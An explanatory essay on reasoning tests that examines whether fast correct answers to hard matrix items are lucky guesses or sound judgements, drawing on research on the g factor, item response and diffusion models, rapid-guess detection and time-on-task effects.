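# Whether a fast answer to a hard problem is a lucky guess or a sound judgement, and what research on the g factor shows

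## What do response time, correctness and g measure?

Psychologists who test reasoning can record whether each answer was right and how long it took. Response time, also called latency, is the time from the appearance of a problem to the recorded answer. Most tests give credit only for correctness, but computers now routinely log response times, and many studies have examined what they add. The g factor, or simply g, is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. Response times matter especially to research on g because one old explanation of this tendency is that able people think faster.

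Suppose two people correctly answer the same hard problem, a grid of figures with one missing and eight options to fill the gap. One takes 12 seconds and the other takes 70. According to an early theory of intelligence described in *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, when two people answer the same items correctly, the faster one is more intelligent. Kyllonen and Zu (2016) are more cautious in *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability*. The faster person may have made a lucky guess. The slower person may be a slow thinker or a careful one, and might have answered correctly in less time if given a reason to hurry.

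### Matrix items, ability and g

The missing-figure problem is a matrix item. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded* (Gonthier, 2023) describes the best-known set, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which each item is a three-by-three grid with an empty cell at the bottom right and eight possible answers. In a very simple item, the top row might hold one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and the empty cell. The number grows along each row and the shape changes from row to row, so the missing cell holds three triangles. Hard items use the same format but combine more rules. One rule may govern shading while another removes from the third cell any line that appears in both of the first two, and the solver has to remember each rule while looking for the next.

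Gonthier's data also show roughly how fast 12 and 70 seconds are. Ninety-seven French undergraduates worked through 18 Raven items with no time limit. The median student took about 11 minutes, or about 37 seconds an item, and the fastest took just under 4 minutes, or about 13 seconds an item. Those averages include the easy items at the start, so 12 seconds on a hard item is very fast, while 70 seconds is unremarkable.

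To turn right and wrong answers into a measurement, psychometricians place people and items on a single scale. A person's position on it is their ability, an item's position is its difficulty, and the difference between the two fixes the chance of a correct answer. In the simplest model

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where θ is the ability and b the difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of the item has an even chance. One unit of ability more raises the chance to 73 per cent, and one unit less lowers it to 27. (More elaborate versions add a floor for guessing, since a blind choice among eight options is right one time in eight.) Item response theory, the family of models to which this formula belongs and, according to *Faster ≠ Smarter*, the most prevalent approach in modern psychometrics, estimates ability from a person's answers to a whole set of items. One answer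 moves the estimate only a little, and under this model it moves it equally for the 12-second and the 70-second solver.

*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* quotes the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who defined a person's ability at a task as the difficulty at which they would have a 50% chance of success, given infinite time. Since nobody takes infinite time, a test measures "effective" ability, the level a person reaches at the pace they work at. De Boeck and Jeon (2019) explain in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* that if the same person had worked more carefully, the test would have shown a higher ability and a lower speed.

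Ability in this sense applies to a single test, whereas g applies across many. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared six measures of children's school performance and found that every pair correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch discrimination and music to 0.83 for classics and French. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Spearman summarised this pattern with one general factor, g. On a typical mental test, g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores.

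Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to a general mental ability. Godfrey Thomson, a critic, showed that the same correlations could arise without such an ability if each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental units and the samples overlap. Higher g therefore means that someone does better than others across a range of tests, but it does not establish why, or whether speed is part of the reason.

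Fluid intelligence is narrower than g. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, use the term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge, whereas g also reflects learned skills such as verbal fluency. Matrix items require almost no learned facts, so psychologists use them as a standard measure of fluid intelligence. Scores on Raven's matrices also correlate with g at around 0.80, among the highest correlations for any test.

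### Speed tests and power tests

A speed test consists of easy items, too many for most people to finish, and the score is the number completed. A power test gives people enough time to attempt every item, the items typically become hard, and the score depends on how many answers are right. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair* sets out this distinction and adds that most real tests mix the two. Testers call a test "speeded" when the score counts right answers but most people run out of time.

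Raven's matrices began as an untimed power test. Gonthier quotes a defence of that design, which argues by analogy that it would make no sense to measure how high people can jump by giving them a fixed time and making them all start from the lowest bar. For practical reasons, many researchers now give the matrices with a time limit.

Kyllonen and Zu review several attempts to find out whether speed and level (how hard a problem one can solve) are the same thing. In an early paper-and-pencil study, students switched to a different coloured pencil when a time limit passed and then finished the test, which gave a score at the limit, a final score and a finishing time. Speed and level formed separate factors, and scores at the limit correlated with both, so a time limit affects what a score means. Lohman later had people rotate and combine figures in their heads. Their speed on simple problems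 did not correlate with their chance of solving complex ones.

In a third study, Wilhelm and Schulze gave people reasoning tasks under a tight time limit and under a limit two and a half times as long. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, or 0.93 after correction for measurement error, so the tasks measured nearly the same thing under both limits. But scores on simple processing-speed tasks correlated more strongly with reasoning scores under the tight limit (0.49) than under the longer one (0.34). A time limit therefore makes a reasoning test partly a measure of speed, so a finding that quick people do well on such a test is partly circular.

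Reacting quickly is also different from answering a hard item quickly, a distinction that *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* emphasizes. Psychologists usually measure processing speed with tasks such as responding to a light, while the time a person spends on a test question depends on higher-level thinking. The 70-second solver could have excellent reactions and still have spent half a minute checking the answer.

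### Lucky guesses and sound judgements

A lucky guess is a right answer from a method that could easily have produced a wrong one, whereas a sound judgement is right because its method is reliable. In the earlier triangle problem, one person works out both rules, pictures three triangles and looks for them among the options. The same method would have worked if the bottom row had held pentagons. Another person notices only that the bottom row contains triangles, finds four options with triangles and picks the one that looks best. If the other three are equally tempting, this person has a one in four chance of being right.

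Researchers call the first strategy constructive matching and the second response elimination. Gonthier notes that elimination often tests only whether an option seems to fit on the surface. But it isn't always guesswork, because if a person's reasons rule out seven of eight options, the eighth is fully justified. Reliability comes in degrees, and many answers rest on a partial insight that makes them more likely to be right but not certain.

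These definitions borrow from epistemology, the study of knowledge, where a correct guess that "C" is the answer to a multiple-choice question is a stock example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* opens with it. Pritchard's *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (2013) distinguishes luck in getting evidence from luck in a belief's being true, given how the person formed it. Someone who happens to pass a door and overhears a reliable colleague has the first kind of luck and still gains knowledge, but the second kind rules knowledge out. Pritchard's preferred test is "safety": in situations much like the actual one, the same way of forming beliefs should still produce true ones. This test seems hard to apply to a matrix item, because its answer is fixed and could not have been otherwise. Pritchard responds with the example of someone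 who flips a coin and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That is true in every possible situation, but the method fails the test because the coin could just as easily have led the person to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Safety is still not enough for knowledge. If a helpful demon rearranged the world to match whatever the coin suggested, the resulting beliefs would always be true but would owe nothing to the believer's ability. Similarly, a leaked answer key is perfectly reliable but involves no reasoning, so on a reasoning test the reliable method has to be the person's own reasoning. Philosophers disagree about the details, and some define luck by a lack of control instead, but most versions keep the contrast between a belief that is true by luck and one that is true because of a good method.

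A tester cannot tell from the record of a single answer how the person reached it. Several answers give better evidence, because someone who picks blindly among eight options has a 1 in 8 chance of getting one hard item right but only a 1 in 512 chance of getting three in a row. Whether response time can help show how the person reached a single answer depends on what the tester compares it with.

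### Four comparisons

"Slower is better" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The ability–speed correlation measures whether people with more ability take longer on average than those with less. It uses one ability level and one typical speed for each person. Its sign varies with the task. People with higher g are quicker on simple tests, but Schirner and colleagues found that they take longer to solve hard matrix items.

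A long response time may show only that the person had reached a harder problem. Hard problems take longer than easy ones, a finding that Bridgeman and Cline replicated across five levels of difficulty. But according to *An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach*, which summarises their work, they also saw large differences in time between people on items of equal difficulty and similar content.

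Researchers can also compare faster and slower answers to the same item. De Boeck and Jeon describe models that estimate any relationship between response time and accuracy that remains after accounting for each person's general ability and speed and each item's difficulty and time demands. The time-on-task effect is the change in the probability of a correct answer associated with a longer response time on an item. It is negative when faster answers are more often correct.

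Finally, researchers can give the same person more or less time, using a deadline or an instruction. This imposes the speed, whereas in the other comparisons people may have chosen their own. De Boeck and Jeon grant that accuracy rises with the time available, but they write that whether it also rises with the time a person takes is "a quite different question".

An invented example illustrates how much these measures can differ. Ana, Ben and Cara each answer 40 equally difficult matrix items with no time limit. The table splits each person's answers into the 20 faster and the 20 slower, and gives every answer in a cell the same time to keep the arithmetic simple.

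| Person | 20 faster answers | 20 slower answers | All 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 s each, 10 right (50%) | 20 s each, 6 right (30%) | 15 s on average, 40% right |
| Ben | 25 s each, 14 right (70%) | 35 s each, 10 right (50%) | 30 s on average, 60% right |
| Cara | 40 s each, 18 right (90%) | 50 s each, 14 right (70%) | 45 s on average, 80% right |

Each of the three people is more accurate on their faster answers, by 20 percentage points. But the last column shows that Cara, the slowest of the three, is also the most accurate overall. If an analyst pooled all 120 answers and ignored who gave them, the 60 fastest would be right 50 per cent of the time and the 60 slowest 70 per cent. The analyst might then conclude that slower answers are more reliable, when for each person the faster ones are.

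Response time alone is a poor guide to how good an answer is. Ben's slower answers take 35 seconds and are right half the time, while Cara's faster answers take 40 seconds and are right nine times in ten. Comparing the solvers who took 12 and 70 seconds raises the same problem, because they are different people. To interpret the 12 seconds, we would need to know whether that is quick for this person on an item of this difficulty.

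The table also doesn't show whether Ana would do better by working faster or slower. Her faster answers are better, but hurrying might not improve the others. She may spend 20 seconds only on the items whose rule she has failed to spot, and would have got those wrong at 10 seconds too. Slowing down to Cara's 45 seconds might not raise her accuracy to Cara's 80 per cent either. To find out what more time would do for Ana, a researcher would have to change her time and measure her accuracy, which an ordinary test does not do. Mutak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* that people who keep to one pace throughout a test usually give the researcher a single speed and a single level of ability each, and estimating how one changes with the other takes several values of both.

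## Is a fast answer well informed, careless or guessed?

A person may answer quickly because the evidence is clear, because they settle for weak evidence, or because they have not worked on the problem. The response time may be the same in all three cases, so psychologists need a model of how people arrive at answers to tell the cases apart. The best known is the drift diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that stops when the person has enough to answer.

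### Evidence, caution and time

In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) apply the model to a display of moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the others reappear in random places, and the viewer presses a key to report the shared direction. The dots may suggest the wrong direction at any instant, so it helps the viewer to combine what they see over time.

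In the model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer pushes it up and evidence for the wrong answer pushes it down. The total rises by an average of v each second, the drift rate, but random noise also moves it in both directions. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches the boundary at +a first, and the wrong answer if noise carries it to the boundary at −a first. The response time is the time the total takes to reach a boundary plus a "non-decision time" for taking in the display and pressing the key.

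The drift rate is high when the evidence is good, either because the problem is easy or because the person is good at it. The distance a measures caution, the amount of evidence the person demands before answering. If we choose units so that the noise equals 1, two short formulas follow, which Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, give in a slightly different notation:

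P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The second formula follows from the first. The total ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so on average it ends at a(2P − 1), which equals a × tanh(av). Since the total rises by v each second on average, dividing this average by v gives the average time.

The table works out four cases, in seconds and without the non-decision time.

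| Drift rate (v) | Caution (a) | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 88% | 19.0 |

The top two rows describe people who are equally cautious and take about the same time. One has good evidence and is right 88 per cent of the time, while the other accepts poor evidence and is right only slightly more often than chance. The second person can improve by demanding more evidence, but tripling the boundary takes eight times as long and adds only 17 percentage points. To reach 88 per cent, they need 19 seconds, 25 times as long as the person with good evidence. Stafford et al. (2020), in *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, found the same kind of curve when they simulated one person at 1,000 different levels of caution.

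The formula for P(correct) has the same form as the item response formula, with 2av in place of ability minus difficulty. A high test score could therefore reflect good evidence, a lot of caution or some of each. This is one way to explain why testers speak of "effective" ability at a person's chosen pace.

### Why right and wrong answers can take different times

In this basic model, right and wrong answers take equally long on average. For every path the running total can take to the correct boundary, a mirror-image path reaches the wrong boundary at the same moment. The path to the correct boundary is e^(2av) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes, because this ratio depends only on where the paths end. With v = 1 and a = 1, the ratio is about 7.4, so at every response time there are about 7.4 right answers for each wrong one, which is 88 per cent again. So if a set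 of decisions all share one drift rate and one level of caution, we can't use their response times to tell which answers are right.

Ratcliff and McKoon point out that data almost always contradict this prediction. Wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder, 1998) explains both patterns by letting parts of the model vary from one decision to the next.

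Suppose first that the quality of the evidence varies between trials. On half the trials a person attends well, takes 400 milliseconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. On the other half they attend badly, take 600 milliseconds and are right 80 per cent of the time. Within each half, right and wrong answers take equally long. Most of the errors, though, come from the slow half (20 out of every 25). Ratcliff and Rouder calculate that the average error therefore takes 560 milliseconds and the average right answer 491.

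The starting point can vary. Someone who expects "left" before the dots appear begins closer to the "left" boundary. If the answer is "right", noise only has to move the total a short way to cause an error, so errors from this starting point are common and quick. Variation in caution has almost the same effect. Based on the table above, if a person with a drift rate of 0.2 sets a at 1 for half their decisions and at 3 for the other half, their average error takes 3.6 seconds and their average right answer takes 5.0.

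Fast answers are therefore more likely than slow ones to be right if the answers differ mainly in the quality of the evidence behind them, but less likely if they differ mainly in how cautiously they were given.

Ratcliff and Rouder found that one person's wrong answers could be faster than their correct ones on easy problems and slower on harder ones. They had three students judge whether squares of black and white pixels were bright or dark, stressing speed in some blocks of trials and accuracy in others. In the accuracy blocks, one student took about 450 milliseconds to classify the easiest squares correctly but only 350 to 400 when wrong. On harder squares, the student's correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and the wrong ones 900 to 1,000. The model reproduced these times and needed only one more parameter, a second setting for the boundaries, to fit the speed blocks as well.

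It is less clear that varying evidence causes slow errors. Researchers usually estimate the variation from the slow errors themselves, so a good fit only weakly supports this explanation. *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* describes a more demanding test. If the drift rate does vary, then giving the model information about what made each trial easier or harder should leave less random variation to explain. The estimate of random variation fell in simulations but hardly changed in a large experimental dataset, and the paper concludes that other mechanisms may contribute to slow errors.

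Dutilh and colleagues (2019) tested how well researchers can tell good evidence from low caution when they don't know the answer in advance. *Vision for the blind* (Smith and Lilburn, 2020) reviews the study. Seventeen teams received 14 sets of data from the moving-dots task. Each set compared two conditions, and the teams had to work out whether the experimenters had changed the clarity of the dots, the instructions about speed, the frequency of each direction, some combination of these, or nothing. Analyses with the full diffusion model were right 73 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes were false reports that non-decision time had changed, and the best analysis was right 93 per cent of the time if these errors are ignored. But the models also tended to show a change in both caution and evidence when only caution had changed, which is the error that matters most here. Some teams did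 well by looking at the response times and error rates without fitting any model.

These results are encouraging for a simple task with plenty of data. Each student in Ratcliff and Rouder's brightness experiment made 8,160 decisions, whereas Gonthier's students answered 18 matrix items.

### From moving dots to reasoning problems

A matrix item has eight options, whereas the dot task has two. Race models allow for more than two options by giving each possible answer its own running total, and the person chooses whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Brown and Heathcote (2008), in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*, proposed a leading example, the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, each total rises in a straight line, independently of the others, and errors arise because the starting points and slopes vary from one decision to the next.

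De Boeck and Jeon describe a race model that Ranger and colleagues designed for tests, in which information supporting the correct answer and misinformation supporting a wrong one accumulate separately. The sum of the two accumulation rates determines speed, and the difference between them determines accuracy. Someone with a firm misconception will therefore answer quickly and wrongly without being careless. The diffusion model can represent this as a negative drift rate. With v = −1 and a = 1, the mean decision time is still 0.76 seconds, but only 12 per cent of the answers are right.

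De Boeck and Jeon fitted the model of Ranger and colleagues to two sets of test items. Together, the model's two quantities correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with ordinary estimates of ability and at 0.96 to 0.98 with ordinary estimates of speed. De Boeck and Jeon conclude that diffusion and race models mostly reinterpret the same two dimensions, ability and speed. When fitted to a reasoning test, these models explain the answers in terms of evidence and caution, but the data may not show whether that explanation is true.

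In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026) propose a model in which the running total tends towards a fixed level instead of rising at a constant rate. That level is positive if the person's ability exceeds the item's difficulty and negative if it falls short. A total that has not reached a boundary for a long time has usually been hovering near that level. The model therefore makes a testable prediction that late answers will be more accurate than early ones when the item is within the person's ability, and less accurate when it is too hard. Majumdar and Bhaktha tried the model on mathematics answers from PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. It predicted answers they had held back nearly as well as the standard model, which treats ability and speed as separate but related traits. They could also use it to find where its account of time and accuracy failed.

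A more basic problem is that all these models describe a single decision. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the diffusion model only for choices that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average and involve one stage, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what may fall outside it. The standard model assumes that evidence arrives at a constant rate during "the second or two" that a decision takes (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, *Diffusion Decision Model*, 2016). Most matrix items take far longer, and Ratcliff and Rouder suggest that in a much longer decision people probably make several attempts, perhaps with different information or a different standard each time.

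Robert Sternberg's work on analogies in the 1970s shows what a model with several steps looks like. De Boeck and Jeon use the example "son is to aunt as daughter is to what?" The solver first has to take in three terms. Comparing "son" with "aunt" gives two differences, sex and generation, and comparing "son" with "daughter" gives one, sex. Applying the two differences to "daughter" gives "uncle". If every term and every difference takes some time, then

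response time = constant + 3 × encoding + 2 × inference + 1 × mapping + 2 × application,

where each word stands for the time that one operation of that kind takes. By giving each person many analogies with different numbers of terms and differences, Sternberg could estimate how long they spent on each kind of step.

Suppose someone notices the change of generation but overlooks the change of sex, and answers "aunt". They finish sooner because they left out a step. They may have been careful about the steps they took, so a single measure of caution would misdescribe the mistake. To apply the diffusion model here, a researcher would have to model a separate build-up of evidence for each step, and De Boeck and Jeon wrote in 2019 that nobody could yet formulate and estimate such a model.

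A wrong answer sometimes suggests how it was reached. Coomans and colleagues, whose work De Boeck and Jeon summarise, compared fast and slow errors in children's arithmetic. For 2 × 80, the answer 40 was more common among the fast errors, which suggests that the child divided instead of multiplying. The answer 600 was more common among the slow errors and is much harder to explain. De Boeck and Jeon describe the fast errors as slips and the slow ones as complicated wrong operations or slow guesses.

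### Guessing as a second process

In the diffusion model, a pure guess would be a decision with no drift and hardly any caution. Test researchers usually treat guessing as a separate process instead. They assume that some answers are guesses and the rest are real attempts, each with its own typical response times and accuracy. This approach doesn't require a theory of how people solve the problem, so it also works for long reasoning items.

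Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a particular right answer was a guess. Take a hard item with five options and some invented numbers. Thirty per cent of the answers are blind guesses, which are right one time in five, and 80 per cent of the guesses take less than 15 seconds. The other 70 per cent are attempts, which are right 70 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of them take less than 15 seconds. To keep the example simple, assume that within each group the fast answers are as accurate as the slow ones. Out of 10,000 answers we would expect:

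| | Guesses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Under 15 seconds | 2,400 | 140 |
| Under 15 seconds and right | 480 | 98 |
| 15 seconds or more and right | 120 | 4,802 |

There are 578 fast right answers, and 480 of them, or 83 per cent, are guesses. Of the 4,922 slower right answers, only 120 are guesses, which is about 2 per cent. The same calculation in terms of odds shows where the difference comes from. For a fast right answer, the odds that it was a guess are

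(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.20 / 0.70) × (0.80 / 0.02) ≈ 4.9 to 1.

The first fraction compares how common guesses and attempts are, the second how often each is right, and the third how often each is fast. Being right lowers the odds that an answer was a guess by a factor of 3.5, but being fast raises them by a factor of 40.

The result is very different on an easy item. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are guesses, with the same speed and accuracy as before, while the attempts are right 95 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of them take less than 15 seconds. Out of 10,000 answers, 5,495 are then both fast and right, and 80 of those, or about 1.5 per cent, are guesses. A quick right answer is suspicious only if few people could have worked the problem out in that time.

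The figure of 83 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that only 2 per cent of real attempts are so fast. If 10 per cent were, guesses would make up about half of the fast right answers. The figure also assumes that we know nothing else about the test-taker. If we knew from the rest of the test that someone guesses on only 1 per cent of items like this one, the chance that their fast right answer was a guess would be about 10 per cent. The other answers of the person who solved a hard item in 12 seconds might therefore give us reason to think they didn't guess.

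Guessing also affects the overall comparison between fast and slow answers. In the hard example, 23 per cent of the fast answers and 66 per cent of the slow ones are right, even though the example assumes that speed does not affect the accuracy of a genuine attempt. The slow answers are right more often only because fewer of them are guesses, but a researcher who ignored guessing could conclude that careful thought had improved them.

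### Detecting rapid guesses

Real testers don't know which answers are guesses. According to *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026), the most common way to identify them is to set a time threshold for each item and treat any faster answer as a rapid guess. A threshold that works well for one item can work badly for another. On the invented hard item, a threshold of 15 seconds would catch 80 per cent of the guesses and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the attempts. On the easy item, it would wrongly flag 60 per cent of the attempts.

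In a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), Wise and Kuhfeld examined more than 200,000 answers to a four-option reading item from MAP Growth, a computerised school test. Answers faster than the threshold for a rapid guess, about 9.5 seconds, were right about 28 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from blind choice. Just above the threshold, accuracy was 42 per cent, and it stayed between 35 and 50 per cent for all longer times.

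Two other findings are stronger evidence of guessing than this jump, which could reflect a steep but continuous improvement as students read more of the question. Wise and Kuhfeld divided the students into five groups by overall test score. Among answers above the threshold, the better students were more often right, but among the rapid answers, accuracy was nearly the same in the top four groups. If the rapid answers had been hasty attempts, the better students would probably have kept some of their advantage. Across 15 reading items, students who answered rapidly also chose option B 30 to 40 per cent of the time whether or not it was correct, and option D only 10 to 20 per cent of the time even when it was correct. People who try to choose at random tend to avoid the first and last options.

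So test-takers who guess rapidly pay little attention to content, but their answers are not truly random, which complicates the methods used to set thresholds between guesses and attempts. One method sets the threshold at the time when accuracy first rises above chance. It assumes that rapid guesses are right exactly as often as blind choices, but on Wise and Kuhfeld's items they were right about a third of the time when the correct answer was B and about a seventh of the time when it was D. Another method assumes that response times form two overlapping humps of a particular mathematical shape, one for guesses and one for attempts, and places the threshold between them. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* lists both assumptions among the major limitations of current methods.

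Some rapid guesses are partly informed. Wise and Kuhfeld describe geometry items in which students choose the flat pattern that folds into a given solid. A student who can't be bothered to imagine the folding may still notice that a cube needs six squares and rule out a pattern with five. A student who has learned a fact thoroughly can also answer almost at once, and a time threshold will misclassify that answer as a guess. Wise and Kuhfeld don't know how often this happens, but they expect it mostly on questions about basic facts or comprehension. It should be much rarer on a hard matrix item, where the solver has to find several rules and combine them.

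To decide whether to trust a person's whole test, researchers often use response-time effort, the share of the person's answers that are not rapid guesses. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compares several ways of setting the time threshold for rapid guesses on a new survey and settles on 5 seconds for every question. A common rule then excludes anyone whose response-time effort is below 0.9, meaning that they guessed rapidly on more than 10 per cent of the questions. The paper calls response time an imperfect measure because students could leave the page while the clock ran. A cutoff as low as 5 seconds also keeps nearly all real attempts but misses many guesses, such as those of a student who looks at a problem for half a minute, gives up and picks an option.

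Mixture models avoid a sharp cutoff. They estimate the speed and accuracy of guesses and attempts from all the data, then give each answer a probability of being a guess, much as in the Bayes calculation above. De Boeck and Jeon describe one by Wang and Xu, which allows the same person to guess on some items and work on others, and one by Meyer, which classifies each person as either a guesser or a problem solver. Wang and Xu's model seems more realistic for most tests. Wise and Kuhfeld note that students often guess on scattered items throughout low-stakes tests, while on high-stakes tests rapid guesses cluster near the end as time runs out. But a mixture model can give wrong results if its assumptions about guesses and attempts are wrong, and it can't identify a guess that took as long as a typical attempt.

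*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) argues that trying to detect guessing from the answers alone is risky. In a low-stakes test, disengaged students gave patterns of answers that looked statistically like random guessing, even though the questions were sound. Testers who use a model based only on the answers may misinterpret such patterns, and the paper recommends adding measures of behaviour or engagement.

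A simpler solution is to remove the options and have people write their own answers. If the hard item asked for a number, a blind guess was right one time in a thousand, and everything else stayed the same, the 2,400 fast guesses would produce two or three right answers, compared with 98 from the fast attempts. The share of guesses among fast right answers would fall from 83 per cent to about 2 per cent. A fast right answer would then be good evidence of a real attempt, although people might guess just as often and their wrong answers would still lower their scores.

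How much a constructed answer helps depends on how many answers seem plausible. If the answer had to be a single digit, one guess in ten would succeed, and 71 per cent of the fast right answers would still be guesses. Someone who constructs the right answer may also have seen the problem before. De Boeck and Jeon warn that cheating can be as fast as guessing, and someone who remembers the solution can type it in a few seconds.

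## On the same problem, are fast answers more often right than slow ones?

Some fast answers come from guessing or cheating, but most people who take a reasoning test work on most of its items and spend longer on some than on others. In the invented example of Ana, Ben and Cara, each person's faster answers were more accurate, although the slowest person was the most accurate overall. On real tests, this pattern is weaker and less regular. Fast answers to an item are usually right somewhat more often than slow ones, but the advantage shrinks as the item gets harder for the person answering it, and on some tests it reverses.

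### Adding response time to the item response formula

In the item response formula, ability minus difficulty equals the log odds of a right answer, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. To estimate the time-on-task effect, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, added response time as a further term:

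log odds = baseline + ability + easiness + (β + person's adjustment + item's adjustment) × log response time

Here β is the average time-on-task effect, and the two adjustments let it vary between people and items. Because the formula uses the logarithm of response time, each doubling of the time multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2^β. Suppose someone has an 80 per cent chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1. If β is −1, an answer that takes twice as long has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance of being right. If β is +1, the odds become 8 to 1, or an 89 per cent chance.

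The data came from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German trial run of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. Interviewers took a laptop to people's homes, and there was no overall time limit. In one reading task, people had to find the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules. In one problem-solving task, they were given a page of search results for job sites and had to bookmark every site that required neither registration nor a fee. The average effect of time on accuracy was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving, which means that doubling the time went with odds of a correct answer about a third lower in reading and almost 50% higher in problem solving.

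Goldhammer and colleagues had predicted this contrast. They distinguish automatic processes, which are fast and practised and need little attention, from controlled ones, which are slow and run one step at a time. Good readers recognise words and follow sentences automatically, so a long time on a reading task is a sign that the reader is struggling. People have no practised routine for a new problem, so a long time may mean that they have carried out all the necessary steps.

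However, the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty. An average person had a 65 per cent chance of getting an average reading task right, but only a 33 per cent chance on an average problem. Within each set, the effect was also more negative (or less positive) on easier tasks and for more skilled people. It was −1.90 for one strong reader on an easy reading task and +0.55 for one weak reader on a hard one. The effect did not detectably differ between reading tasks that only required people to find information and those that required them to interpret or evaluate it. The positive effect in problem solving may also have a more mechanical cause. Nobody can check all the job sites without opening several pages, so anyone who stops early will be both fast and wrong, whatever kind of thinking they used.

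### Raven's matrices

Matrix items test the theory better, because finding the rules and keeping track of them seems a clear case of controlled thinking. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015), in *More is not Always Better*, therefore expected slow answers to be more accurate, but found the opposite. They gave 36 of Raven's advanced items to 230 German school and university students in a laboratory, with no time limit. The average effect of time on accuracy was −0.65. By their formula, an average student on an average item has an 85 per cent chance of being right at the average time, 90 per cent at half that time and 78 per cent at double.

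The effect again depended on difficulty. For 25 of the items, the researchers knew how many rules the solver had to find. The estimated effect was −1.18 with one rule, −0.87 with two, −0.56 with three, −0.25 with four and +0.06 with five. On one-rule items, an answer that took twice as long had less than half the odds of being right, but on five-rule items the extra time made almost no difference. The effect also depended on ability. It was −1.23 for one of the best students on an easy item and +0.20 for one of the weakest on a hard item.

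These students found most of the test easy. They got 74 per cent of the answers right, and only five of the 36 items were too hard for more than half of them. The result is therefore better evidence about items people can solve than about very hard ones.

An online study with a harder test and a more varied group found no clear overall effect of time on accuracy. In it, 478 German adults worked on 38 matrix items with between one and five rules, building each answer from a set of symbols. The average item had a success rate of 39 per cent. On items with one rule, fast answers were more accurate among both abler and weaker people. With two or three rules, fast answers were more accurate among the abler people, but slow ones were more accurate among the weaker. With four rules, slow answers were more accurate in both groups.

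The design may have made slow answers look more accurate than they were. Each item had a 90-second limit, and the researchers discarded the 6 per cent of answers that reached it, because most were probably unfinished. If they had counted those answers as slow failures, the advantage of slow answers on hard items would have been smaller.

### Four tests taken by the same people

*Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (Krämer, Koch and colleagues, 2023) uses four tests taken by the same group of people, which makes the tests easier to compare. The group consisted of applicants to German medical schools, who took the tests online as practice for their admission exam, unsupervised and without a time limit. Many seem to have clicked through just to see the questions. After excluding them and a few others, the researchers kept 2,640 of the 4,527 people who had finished.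 They also left out individual answers that took less than five seconds or 250 seconds or more.

The table shows how many answers were right on each test, the average effect, and what that effect implies for an answer that takes twice as long.

| Test | Answers right | Time-on-task effect | Odds of being right if the time doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figural reasoning (matrix items) | 64% | −0.60 | 34% lower |
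| Numerical reasoning | 53% | −0.23 | 15% lower |
| Science knowledge | 49% | −0.08 | 5% lower |
| Verbal reasoning | 63% | +0.34 | 27% higher |

Krämer and colleagues randomly assigned the applicants to ten sets of matrix items, and the estimated effect of response time on accuracy was negative in every set, from −0.22 to −1.21. The effect was smallest in the group with the lowest success rate (50 per cent) and largest in the group with the highest (72 per cent). When the researchers divided people and items into thirds, slow answers were more accurate overall only for the weakest third of people on the hardest third of items.

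But we can't predict from a test's success rate alone whether fast or slow answers will more often be right. The verbal test was as easy as the matrix test, but slow answers to it were more often right. It was also a less consistent test, so its items may have called for quite different methods, and rereading helps with some of these.

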